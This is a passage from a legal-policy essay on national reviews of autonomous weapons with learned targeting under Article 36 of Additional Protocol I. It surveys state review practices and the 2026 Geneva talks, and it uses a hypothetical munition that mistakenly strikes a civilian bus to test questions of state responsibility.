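A weapon that keeps learning in the field is harder to review, because the version that attacks may be one nobody has tested. Tattersall and Copeland propose that reviewers examine the data the software learns from, its training and the controls on how far it can adapt. They think a review is possible if the reviewers know the weapon's effects, even if they cannot tell exactly how the software will produce them. But the effect that matters for the munition is which vehicle it destroys, and further learning could change that. Unless the state can keep such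 changes within limits it has tested, it is safer to forbid learning in the field and test each new version before release.

McKee and Colclough's main concern is that the US Army's centralised process cannot keep pace with innovation at the front. They suggest that legal advisers in military units carry out preliminary reviews, that regional headquarters review modifications to approved systems, and that a central board use AI to decide which cases are most urgent. Of these, regional review best suits retraining, because the lawyers could concentrate on what had changed. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their lawyers on the battlefield will always have the technical knowledge to review an AI system, or the opportunity to consult people who do. A quick local review would be much safer with a standard set of tests that every update had to pass.

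### If the review was missing or flawed

Article 36 does not specify the consequences of failing to review a weapon, so the general rules of state responsibility apply. A party that fields a new weapon without reviewing it has breached the article, even if nobody ever launches the weapon. The party must end the breach by carrying out the review. Suspending use of the weapon until then would be sensible, though the article does not expressly require it.

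The missing review does not by itself make a later strike unlawful. If the army had never reviewed the munition and it destroyed a tank, the attack could still comply with every rule on targeting. In the claim over the bus, the claimant could rely on the breach of Article 36, but reparation covers only injury that the breach caused. If competent reviewers would have approved the same munition on the same conditions, the missing review did not cause the harm to the passengers. The claimant would have a much better case with evidence that reviewers would have insisted on a setting to abandon the attack.

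A missing review also weakens the defence of reasonable mistake. The commander may have reasonably assumed that the ministry had checked the weapon, but a court that examined the precautions taken by the officials who supplied it would find that they had little basis for trusting the weapon.

A poor review is harder to challenge. Article 36 requires a state to "determine" whether a weapon is lawful, which could make every wrong answer a breach. But the commentary's test refers to the use that reviewers anticipated at the time, so an honest error based on adequate evidence is probably not a breach. Officials who merely accepted the manufacturer's claims, or who could not understand the test results, have not determined whether the weapon is lawful.

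Between those extremes, the claimant has no agreed standard to apply and may never see the review file. A court could use the ICRC's guide as a benchmark, although it is not binding. The guide recommends keeping an archive of decisions, so a ministry that says it conducted a review should have some record of it. If the record shows the reviewers found the weapon unlawful and the ministry bought it anyway, the state has almost no defence. The ICRC considers that such a finding should stop the purchase "as a matter of law".

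Sometimes the review is sound but the commander ignores its conditions. The strike is still the state's act, and ignoring a condition in a manual does not in itself breach international law. But if the manual required fresh reconnaissance and the commander launched without it, the manual is good evidence that the precaution was feasible.

### If the review was sound and the weapon still failed

Buchan describes the review as a way for states to reduce their risk of being responsible for violations. If the reviewers did their work properly, the state has complied with Article 36, and their approval helps to show that the army's trust in the munition was reasonable. If a reasonable mistake prevents a breach of the rule of distinction, this evidence is a good answer to a claim under that rule. If every strike on civilians is a breach, the approval is no defence, because a state cannot make its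 own conduct lawful by approving it in advance.

The review file can also weaken the state's legal defense, because the error rate recorded in it undermines a plea of force majeure. But a government that tested less to avoid creating such evidence would risk failing to exercise due diligence.

An approval loses value as conditions change. Before the first strike, the army could reasonably rely on a sound review that was two years old. If it cited the same review to defend the strike on the second bus, the claimant could reply that the reviewers had not known about the first strike.

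## How do states review learning weapons in practice?

Most states bound by Article 36 probably have no procedure for reviewing weapons. In those states, nobody would have asked about the munition's training images before the army bought it. A few of the states that do have reviewers have published the rules their reviewers follow.

### How many states review their weapons

When the ICRC (2006) published its guide to weapons reviews, only nine states had confirmed to it that they had a review procedure: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Jevglevskaja, who made the most recent detailed count, found at least 20 such states in research that runs to about 2021.

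Jevglevskaja's evidence is better for some of these states than for others. Besides the ICRC's nine, she interviewed the reviewing authorities in Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland. The other seven are on her list mainly because of what they told other governments. During talks on unexploded munitions, Argentina, Denmark and Mexico said that they respected Article 36. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Finland, Italy and Russia said that they complied with it, and Israel presented its approach in 2016. Denmark has since published its regulation. A statement of compliance alone does not show that a state has reviewed any weapons.

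Two of the 20, the United States and Israel, are not parties to the Protocol, which leaves 18 of the 174 parties she counted, or about one in ten. Some of the other parties may rely on reviews by the states that sell them weapons, which Buchan thinks Article 36 does not allow. At the Geneva session that ended on 4 September 2026, Ukraine's delegate also said that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

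### The United States

The United States had a formal review procedure by 1974, three years before the Protocol. The procedure now rests on department policy, under which military lawyers review each weapon or weapon system that the armed forces acquire. Buchan points out that this policy does not cover means and methods of warfare in general. A 1979 Army regulation, since replaced, also counted only the components of a weapon that directly injure people or damage property. Under such a definition, the munition's explosive charge would need a review, but a classifier that the army bought separately might not.

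As a second check, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part at both stages, joined by the head of research at the first and the head of acquisition at the second. Some weapons are exempt, including crew-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack, which would probably cover a battery like the Patriot. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approval for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

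The directive requires tests to give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, so a good score on familiar images is not enough. Testers must also analyse unanticipated behaviour that emerges in complex surroundings. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. The munition in the bus example would apparently satisfy this last rule, because it struck within the limits the commander had set. The rule would not have required it to stop just because it lost the video link.

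If engineers change a weapon after its main operational tests, they must test it again to check that its safety features still work. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this includes changes that result from machine learning. The modified weapon also needs new approval from senior officials if its algorithms, intended targets, expected surroundings or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the version they approved.

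The directive's term for what happened to the bus is an "unintended engagement", and one of its stated purposes is to make failures that could lead to such engagements less likely and less harmful. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), defines the term as damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. It lists jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. Under American policy, planners should therefore prepare for failures they cannot specify in advance, but the policy does not address whether the state is legally responsible for them.

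The directive may already have changed. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS recommends that the new text treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would remove any doubt about whether a separately purchased classifier needs approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends only tightening the existing definitions.

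Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense a week after the memorandum. He worried that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force, and he asked how the department would reduce those risks. The update was due by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

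### The United Kingdom and Australia

The United Kingdom is a party to the Protocol, so its reviews fulfil a treaty obligation. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry them out. In a 2016 document that Buchan quotes, the ministry promised a further review after "any change in a systems' use or capability". Read literally, this promise covers much retraining, since engineers retrain a classifier to change what it can recognise.

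In Geneva in 2026, the British delegate preferred a narrower test than the 2016 wording. A state would review a modified weapon again if the change had a *material* impact on how the weapon finds and attacks targets, or on its anticipated effects. She said this standard was more familiar to people who do legal reviews. The difference could matter for an update that improves a classifier's average accuracy but makes it worse at recognising buses. Lawyers would review that update under the 2016 wording because the capability has changed, but under the narrower test someone would first have to notice that the effect on buses is material.

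The United Kingdom also did not want to require simulations in every case, because a state can sometimes establish a weapon's performance by other means. That is reasonable for a shell, but simulation may be the cheapest way to test a learned classifier on hundreds of kinds of civilian vehicle with netting on them, provided the simulated heat patterns are realistic.

Australia, another party, has the broadest published commitment of the states described here. In its April 2024 guide, its defence department says that the review of autonomous weapons "will be expanded" to cover a weapon from inception through acquisition and into service. In the bus example, reviewers who were still responsible for the munition could have learned about the netting, but only if someone had sent them pictures from the front. The guide states an intention and does not show that Australia has yet reviewed a learned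 weapon in service.

Australia told the Geneva meeting that realistic simulations help to give confidence in a system. It would accept a weapon that is not fully predictable or explainable if people can predict and explain its behaviour well enough to inform their judgement and make sure that its effects are lawful. This standard suits learned software better than a demand for complete explanations, but reviewers must still decide how much prediction and explanation is enough.

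### The Netherlands and Sweden

In 1978, the Dutch defence minister set up a committee to advise on the legality of weapons. In a 2017 paper for the Geneva talks, the Netherlands and Switzerland explained that if a ministry buys and installs a targeting sensor as part of a missile system, reviewers must consider the sensor when they review the missile. By the same logic, they would have to consider the munition's classifier, since the munition cannot choose a target without it.

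The two governments also defined a method of warfare as the general way a force uses a weapon, rather than the tactics of a particular unit. A policy of sending hundreds of munitions over busy roads might be a method in this sense, though a single launch over one road is not. Buchan gives deploying drone swarms as an example. A review of such a policy could consider how many civilians are likely to die in total, which the rule of proportionality does not clearly cover. American reviewers examine only weapons and weapon systems and have no duty to review methods.

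Sweden's procedure is as old as the American one. A government ordinance requires the armed forces and the procurement agency to report weapons projects, including modifications, to a review delegation at an early stage. The delegation includes legal, military, medical and technical experts. It answers to the government instead of the armed forces, which makes it more independent of the buyer than a legal office inside a defence ministry. If a project does not meet the requirements of international law, the delegation can call for a different design, an alternative weapon or limits on its use. The mix of experts might make the delegation more likely to spot a gap in the training images, although nothing in the ordinance is specific to learned software.

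Neither country's rules deal specifically with unintended engagements, and both procedures begin only with a new or modified weapon.

### China, Russia, Israel, India and Turkey

Of these five military powers, only China and Russia are parties to the Protocol. Russia is therefore bound to review weapons like the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. It told the Geneva group in 2019 that it complies with Article 36, but outsiders cannot tell from this general assurance whether it has reviewed such weapons.

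Jevglevskaja does not include China among her 20 states, and she lists it with Brazil as sceptical that national reviews are useful for autonomous weapons. A party can hold that view and still be required to carry out the reviews.

Israel reviews its weapons but has not called this a customary duty. Buchan discusses two of its systems. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as military targets. People make the final decisions, so these are not autonomous weapons. But he considers both to be means of warfare that a party would have to review, because they feed directly into targeting. On that view, a learned system should receive a legal review even when it only recommends targets.

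Neither India nor Turkey is on Jevglevskaja's list. India has expressed scepticism about Article 36 reviews in general, and little is publicly known about whether Turkey reviews weapons at all. If either state had launched the munition, a claimant would have to rely on the narrower customary duty to check a weapon before fielding it, instead of Article 36.

### What governments publish

No government appears to have published a legal review, an audit or an inspector's report on a weapon with learned targeting. The closest published statement comes from Malik and colleagues, who write that governments have not made public a single Article 36 review of a cyber tool driven by AI. The best public documents on a comparable failure are still those about the Patriot, whose criteria people wrote by hand.

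States have been more willing to discuss their procedures. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting that Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025, after two earlier ones in Sydney. Government experts spent the first day describing how their countries review weapons, especially autonomous ones. Such meetings can improve practice, because a state with no procedure can copy one that works. But an account of who sits on a review committee does not show how many weapons the committee has rejected, what conditions it attached to the others, or what error rates it accepted.

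In the United States, the Pentagon must tell Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09, and must report regularly until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, according to the Congressional Research Service. The public learns much less. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has not been forthcoming about how it has applied the directive's review process.

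### Failures outside expected use

Of the systems described here, the American one comes closest to requiring evidence about unexpected failures. Analysing unanticipated behaviour differs from measuring an error rate on a known set of images. Engineers who took the requirement seriously might combine unusual features, such as netting, smoke and hot engines, to see which combinations confuse the classifier.

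However, the emphasis on an adaptive enemy could lead testers to the wrong combinations. Testers who think about countermeasures will ask how the enemy might hide a tank, but in the bus example civilians adapted. The directive's reference to realistic operating environments is broad enough to include them, but it contains no instruction to study how civilians near a front line change their behaviour.

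The published rules are weaker on reporting from the field. None clearly requires a unit that has struck the wrong target to tell the people who approved the weapon. Australia's plan to review weapons in service would depend on such reports. American officials who approved a weapon may need to review it again if somebody modifies it, but the munition that hit the first bus had not been modified. The unit would report the strike to its headquarters, and investigators would open a file. The reviewers might never hear of it, although they had the list of training images and were better placed than almost anyone to suspect the netting.

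At the Geneva session in September 2026, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them reconstruct how a weapon functioned. They suggested adding this to the rules on investigation and reporting, where they thought it would have the most practical relevance. Keeping records would be a first step because it would preserve the evidence, but someone would still have to send the logs to the reviewers.

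### Secret and self-judged

Critics object that the state that wants the weapon also decides whether it is lawful, usually in secret. Buchan reports that secrecy makes reviews uneven in intensity and raises doubts about whether states carry them out rigorously or at all. At a 2016 meeting in Geneva, some delegations saw limited value in national reviews without common international standards. Jevglevskaja, who attended the 2019 talks, observed that speakers mentioned Article 36 so often that a lay listener could easily conclude that most states in the room conducted reviews conscientiously.

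The states that run reviews reply that the files contain information an enemy could use. This concern is serious for learned software, because an enemy who read about the classifier's weakness with netting could use it to provoke strikes on civilians. These states offer to share their methods instead. France has recommended that governments exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together. In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a set of good practices. The United Kingdom argued in 2026 that voluntary exchange builds international confidence in the standards states apply.

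The reply justifies withholding test results and technical details, but not everything else. A government could publish how many weapons it reviewed in a year, how many it rejected or restricted, and whether the reviewers had seen tests on civilian objects, without helping anyone deceive a classifier. Sharing methods also does not resolve the objection that states judge their own weapons, because a ministry can follow an excellent procedure on paper and still resolve every doubt in favour of its own programme.

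A legislative committee with access to classified information could check the reviewers without publishing their files. Malik and colleagues propose something similar for autonomous cyber weapons. A government would have to notify the committee within 72 hours of authorising the use of such a weapon, and the committee could question the responsible staff in closed session. They prefer questioning to a written summary because staff can easily write a summary with little substance but would find it hard to keep false testimony consistent. They say they know of no direct test of this idea.

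They also examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude particular ongoing operations. This obstacle might be smaller for Article 36 reviews, because the review file of a weapon already in service is not an operation. However, most of the six bodies oversee intelligence agencies and have no general authority over what an army buys. India's defence committee does oversee the defence ministry but has no statutory right to classified operational briefings. Even a committee with full access would publish only a redacted finding, from which the families of foreign victims might not learn whether the reviewers had ever seen a test on a bus.

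## What have governments agreed at the Geneva talks?

Governments have not agreed on what a state must check when it reviews its own weapons, which makes it harder to hold a state to account for reviews it conducts in secret. They have tried to agree in Geneva, mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all parties to the CCW. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts first met three times between 2014 and 2016, and the parties then set up the group at their 2016 Review Conference. The group decides by consensus, so a single party can keep any sentence out of its reports.

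### From guiding principles to a draft text

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles also repeat the duty to check whether new weapons are lawful, and ask states to assess and reduce risks when they design, test and deploy weapons. None of the principles deals with a weapon that fails even though everyone took proper care.

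Governments came closer to the law of state responsibility three years later, when they recalled in GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) that every internationally wrongful act of a state entails its responsibility, including acts that involve autonomous weapons. This restates the first of the ILC Articles and adds the clause about autonomous weapons, so a state would find it hard to argue that the Articles do not apply to them. But the statement applies only if a wrongful act has occurred, and the parties to a claim over the strike on the bus would dispute whether the strike was wrongful.

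In its 2023 report, the group stated that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and, where necessary, should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. The commander in the bus example set most of these limits by restricting the munition to armoured vehicles, four kilometres of road and thirty minutes.

The rolling text of December 2025 was much more detailed. It was a provisional draft, and governments would agree to no part of it until they agreed to all of it. In its section on responsibility, the GGE on LAWS wrote that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS". In the case of the bus, those decisions would include buying, approving and launching the munition. The phrase does not make a state responsible for every result of a lawful decision, so the main dispute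 about unforeseeable failures remains open.

One measure in that draft would probably have been the most useful to the passengers' families. It was that states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A munition that abandoned its attack when jamming cut the video link would have met this standard and spared the bus. But the measure was worded as "should", and the "and/or" would let a state claim to comply by fitting an off-switch that works only while the video link is working.

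### The last week of talks

The text changed several times in 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a new rolling text from 5 June, a draft final report from 7 July, a revised draft from 3 September and the final report. The group adopted that report on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, is the fullest published account of what changed at the end. It compares the final report with the June text and finds that many of the safeguards were removed. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarises an investigation by the *Washington Post*. American and Russian diplomats reportedly pushed through many of the deletions on the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off and no civil society observers present. Each country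 brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

Austria's delegate complained a week later that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The remark comes from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Speech-recognition software produced this and the other UN transcripts of the talks. They are not official records, and they contain obvious errors.

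The table compares the December text with the later drafts and the adopted elements. The last column relies on Hankyoreh 21 for what was deleted and on the chair's summary and Turkey's closing statement for what remained.

| Subject | December 2025 | Drafts of June to September 2026 | Adopted on 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Ban on use | Ban kept in June and July | Ban deleted |
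| Legal reviews | States "should" review new weapons, and changes with a "significant" impact | "Must", in line with each state's obligations; dispute over which changes count | Review of new weapons kept; review of changes deleted |
| Predictability and explainability | Neither word appears, but people should understand a weapon's limits and anticipated effects | Both words added, with reliability and traceability | All four words deleted; the requirement of understanding kept |
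| Responsibility and investigation | Responsibility stays with people and states; states must have internal mechanisms to investigate | Similar, with proposals to widen the duty to investigate | Measures on responsibility and accountability kept |

### Effects that nobody can anticipate

The December and June texts both prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. Hankyoreh 21 reports that on 2 September Israel asked to drop "anticipated" and keep only "limited". Israel argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available, and that a weapon can be lawful even if its user cannot foresee its effects. It added that the unexpected happens often in battle. The United States also objected to the wording, but because another paragraph already allowed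 the use of these weapons only in accordance with international law.

Austria found the objections hard to understand, because the ban had long been in the draft without complaint and, in Austria's view, fully reflected existing law. The ICRC agreed, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed the ban among the provisions that governments had to keep, as a way of putting the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks into practice.

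Israel had a point about the wording, because Additional Protocol I forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot *limit* as the Protocol requires, and does not mention anticipating them. But it is difficult for an attacker to limit an effect it has not anticipated at all, and anticipation need not be perfect. In another discussion, according to a United Nations transcript, a delegate wanted to keep "anticipated" in the paragraph on human control because the legal standard is forward-looking and "not of perfect prediction".

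The ban would have helped the claim over the bus only a little. The army had anticipated that the munition would wrongly match some civilian vehicles, and had limited where and for how long it could search. It had not anticipated the effect of netting. A court would still have had to choose between a broad and a narrow description of the failure, as it must under other rules. The ban would have helped the claimant because it addressed the weapon's effects, so the commander's honest belief about the target would have mattered less. Without the ban, the claimant has to rely on the older argument that an unpredictable weapon is indiscriminate.

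An army might cite the deletion as evidence that states had refused to accept such a rule. This argument would be weak, because the United States objected that the ban repeated existing law, and deleting a redundant ban does not reject that law. But Israel's objection was more substantial, and because the final bargaining was private, a court could not easily establish which objection prevailed.

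### Legal reviews

The paragraph on legal reviews became stronger in one respect. In December, governments had written that states "should" conduct reviews, and had listed reviews among measures additional to states' legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected in March that Article 36 already requires reviews, and wanted the words about additional measures removed so that the list could become the basis for binding rules. By September the draft used "must", but qualified it with a reference to each state's existing obligations.

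Ukraine defended the paragraph on 2 September, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Its delegate called the review of weapons "an emerging standard of international law" and thought adopting the paragraph could help the standard develop, whatever kind of document it ended up in. He denied that the paragraph would impose Article 36 on states that had chosen not to join the Protocol. He said reviews were especially important for technologies whose capabilities people do not entirely understand.

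This argument is more useful to future claimants than to the families in the bus example. An emerging standard does not yet bind anyone, so a state outside the Protocol could reply that it owed at most the narrower customary duty. The families' best argument would be that the state had joined a consensus that reviews are important. That might persuade a court that a review was a reasonable precaution, which is relevant to due diligence even if the state had no separate duty to conduct one.

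Governments also disagreed about which changes to an approved weapon should lead to another review. The December text referred to changes with a "significant" impact on how the weapon finds and attacks targets, or on its anticipated effects. A later draft used "substantial", which worried Belgium and Mexico. The United Kingdom preferred its narrower test of a "material" impact, and Mozambique thought this word would be clearer. Some delegations wanted to drop the paragraph on changes or merge it with the one on new weapons. Ukraine replied that the two covered different things and that the paragraph on changes was an important safeguard. Spain and Peru also wanted to keep it.

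The adopted report has no such paragraph, according to Hankyoreh 21. The paragraph would not have changed the outcome of the first strike on the bus, because the munition's software had not changed since its approval. The loss matters for the army that retrains its classifier to recognise tanks covered in tyres. Nothing in the elements calls for a review of the new version, although Article 36 may do so if the change is big enough to make the weapon "new".

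The definition that governments adopted could have the opposite effect. It covers weapons and other components that are "operating together" and can find and attack a target by themselves. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out that this is looser than earlier drafts, which required the components to be functionally integrated. A sensor or an analytical program might now count as part of a weapon just because it can feed information into an attack, and might then need an Article 36 review. Sari is unsure whether governments intended this. If they did, a ministry could hardly claim that a classifier it had bought separately needed no review.

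The munition clearly falls within the definition. Delegates had asked about an exception for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on the last day that this means a group the attack's planners have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects to attack, the exception does not apply. The commander had a report of four particular vehicles, but the munition searched for anything that resembled an armoured vehicle.

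### Predictability and traceability

The demand for predictable weapons was a recent addition to the drafts. The December text asked that people in the chain of command understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, but it did not contain the words "predictable" or "explainable". The June draft added that states should be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a weapon works. The adopted text therefore lost little on this point compared with the December text, but a great deal compared with the drafts that most delegations were defending in September.

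Russia, India and Israel said on 2 September that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. Turkey argued the next day that nobody can realistically demand absolute predictability from a learning system. Pakistan agreed that absolute predictability was unattainable but said a weapon still had to be predictable. They disagreed about how predictable a weapon must be, so several delegations wanted to add a qualifying adverb.

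According to the United Nations transcript, Australia suggested "adequately", in keeping with its view that a weapon need not be fully predictable. Singapore supported restoring "adequately" or "sufficiently" because other delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard the text would set. France and Japan took the same view, and the United Kingdom proposed "sufficiently".

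In the bus example, the outcome would have depended on the word "adequately". The munition was adequately predictable if a state may rely on tests of 1,500 civilian vehicles and forty flights, but not if adequacy depends on the traffic actually using the road, where some buses had netting. A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered a definition that would have favoured the army, because it required only that people could reliably expect the weapon's behaviour "under foreseeable conditions of use". The army would argue that it could not have foreseen netting on buses.

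The British delegate said that "traceable" and the related terms have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers use them widely. Traceability generally refers to the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker after a strike. She thought the idea so close to explainability that the text could mention explainability alone.

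For a claimant, however, traceability and explainability are quite different. It may never be possible to explain why a hot engine and netting together produced a score of 0.94. But a state that kept its training images, test results and software versions could show investigators that the images included no civilian vehicle under netting. The Nottingham delegate's definition of traceability came closer to this kind of record-keeping, as it included recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Italy called traceability and explainability important safeguards against unintended engagements.

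The chair's revised draft of 3 September took the opposite approach to the British proposal. It apparently kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable", but according to the United Nations transcript, Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing. A day later all four words were gone. Moon A-young of Peacemomo, a Korean peace group that followed the session, told Hankyoreh 21 that removing them weakens the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident. She is right about the elements, though a court can still draw inferences when a state has kept no records.

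Utrecht University had tried to prepare for such an outcome. In a joint statement with an Asian law institute, its delegate argued that IHL does not separately require predictability, but that the rules on precautions and proportionality presuppose it, since nobody can weigh effects they cannot foresee. She favoured spreading the substance of the four labels across the text over collecting the labels in one paragraph, so that the substance would survive even if governments could not agree on the labels. She thought the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate already reflected predictability, but that ban was deleted too.

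According to the chair's summary, the remaining requirement is that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The army could argue that its commander understood the 0.2% error rate and the warnings about snow and smoke. The claimant could argue that nobody understands a weapon's limitations without knowing which vehicles the engineers never tested. The claimant's argument is better, because the state had information about the gap in the training images from the start.

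### Responsibility and investigation

Governments argued less about responsibility. Mozambique's delegate said on 2 September that increased autonomy "should not create a gap in responsibility or accountability", and nobody in that debate disagreed. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement from the March session, had welcomed the principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The principle is easy to accept because it rules out only one bad argument, that the munition rather than the army was responsible for what happened to the bus. It does not help a claimant if the army accepts that it launched the munition but denies that it broke any rule.

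The December text also required states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and to take appropriate action. The word "may" means that an army could not refuse to investigate the bus merely because it believed the commander had made a reasonable mistake, since only an investigation could show whether that was so.

The word "internal" was more controversial. Peru could accept a broader reference to "effective mechanisms". Ukraine maintained that the duties to suppress violations and to investigate reflect customary law and do not lie exclusively within a state's own jurisdiction. Mozambique wanted each state to decide how to carry them out. On Ukraine's view, other governments would have reason to ask what the army had found out about the bus, while a duty limited to internal mechanisms would let the army keep the results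 to itself.

In his summary, the chair listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the contents of the adopted report but did not mention investigation, so it is unclear how much of the December wording on investigation remains in the report. If that wording was removed, the existing duties to investigate would still apply.

The December text refers to malfunctions only indirectly. Under the draft, states should provide understandable controls, instructions and training to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", but there is no stated consequence for a state whose weapon still strikes the wrong target. When delegates discussed the responsibility paragraphs on the afternoon of 2 September, none of them proposed a rule on liability for malfunctions, with or without fault. The nearest suggestion came from the legal adviser of IHLYI, a non-governmental participant. She wanted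 states to make it easier for victims to bring civil claims for full reparation, but she was speaking of combatants who deliberately target civilians. She also raised the possible responsibility of individuals in private companies who design, program or test these weapons. Neither idea would make the state pay for an unintentional classifier error.

### What legal force do the elements have?

The elements are not a treaty. The group was asked to draft them "without prejudging" the nature of any future instrument, and Denmark's delegate noted, before they were adopted without a vote, that they were not binding treaty text.

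Turkey made the point at greater length on 4 September, in a statement that it asked the chair to put on record. According to the unofficial United Nations transcript, its delegate said the elements do not create new legal obligations or expand existing ones. She said that "must", including in the paragraph on legal reviews, applies only to the extent that a state already has the obligation. Turkey is not party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not accept that these paragraphs state customary law. The delegate added that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

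A claimant who wanted to use the elements as evidence of custom would have to explain why a participant had expressly denied that they were, although one government's statement does not settle how others understand the text. Turkey's last point could also matter in practice, because the training images would be the families' best evidence. The statement prevents a claimant from citing the elements as a reason to disclose the images, but it does not give a state any right to withhold them from a court.

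The elements could still help a little with a claim about due diligence. If a government has joined a consensus that people should be able to understand a weapon's effects in different circumstances, it can hardly argue that expecting this of its own army is unreasonable.

### Existing law or a new treaty?

Governments disagree about whether these weapons need new rules. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that IHL applies fully to weapons with AI, and that he saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions. He expected autonomous weapons to bring large advantages, including for compliance with IHL. He accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Turkey also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. The United States has preferred non-binding rules.

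This position has a serious legal case behind it. The ILC Articles and the targeting rules apply whatever technology an army uses, so nobody needs a new treaty to attribute the strike on the bus to the state or to ask whether the army took feasible precautions. A hurried treaty might also set weaker standards than existing law. Sweden's delegate warned during the September session that the text must not undermine that law, and the fate of the ban on unanticipated effects suggests that the risk was real.

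People disagree about what existing law requires. Austria's delegate argued that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law, and that governments need legal clarity. One example is the disagreement over whether an honest mistake breaches the rule of distinction, which no draft in Geneva would have resolved. The December text repeated the ban on making civilians "the object of an attack" without specifying whether a breach requires intent.

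Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and by September 2026 more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, an article from the November conference, gives a later figure. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted text does not reflect all the progress made but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

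The ICRC wants a treaty to go beyond existing law in two ways. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, because the ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not risk hitting civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a target because it is carrying soldiers. The bus may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes, whereas a tank would still be a military object.

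Neither proposal would have prohibited the munition in the bus example, because it was designed to target armoured vehicles, which are military by nature, rather than people. The ICRC's restriction covers targets whose status changes, whereas the munition misidentified an object. The restriction would not reveal the problem with netting, but it would help indirectly, since a classifier trained only on tanks should be easier to test than one that also has to recognise buses carrying soldiers.

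### The decision of 21 November 2026

The group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria argued beforehand that another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. Russia wanted a new mandate that kept the group as a forum for discussion. The United Kingdom and China hoped for a mandate with broad support but did not commit themselves to a treaty.

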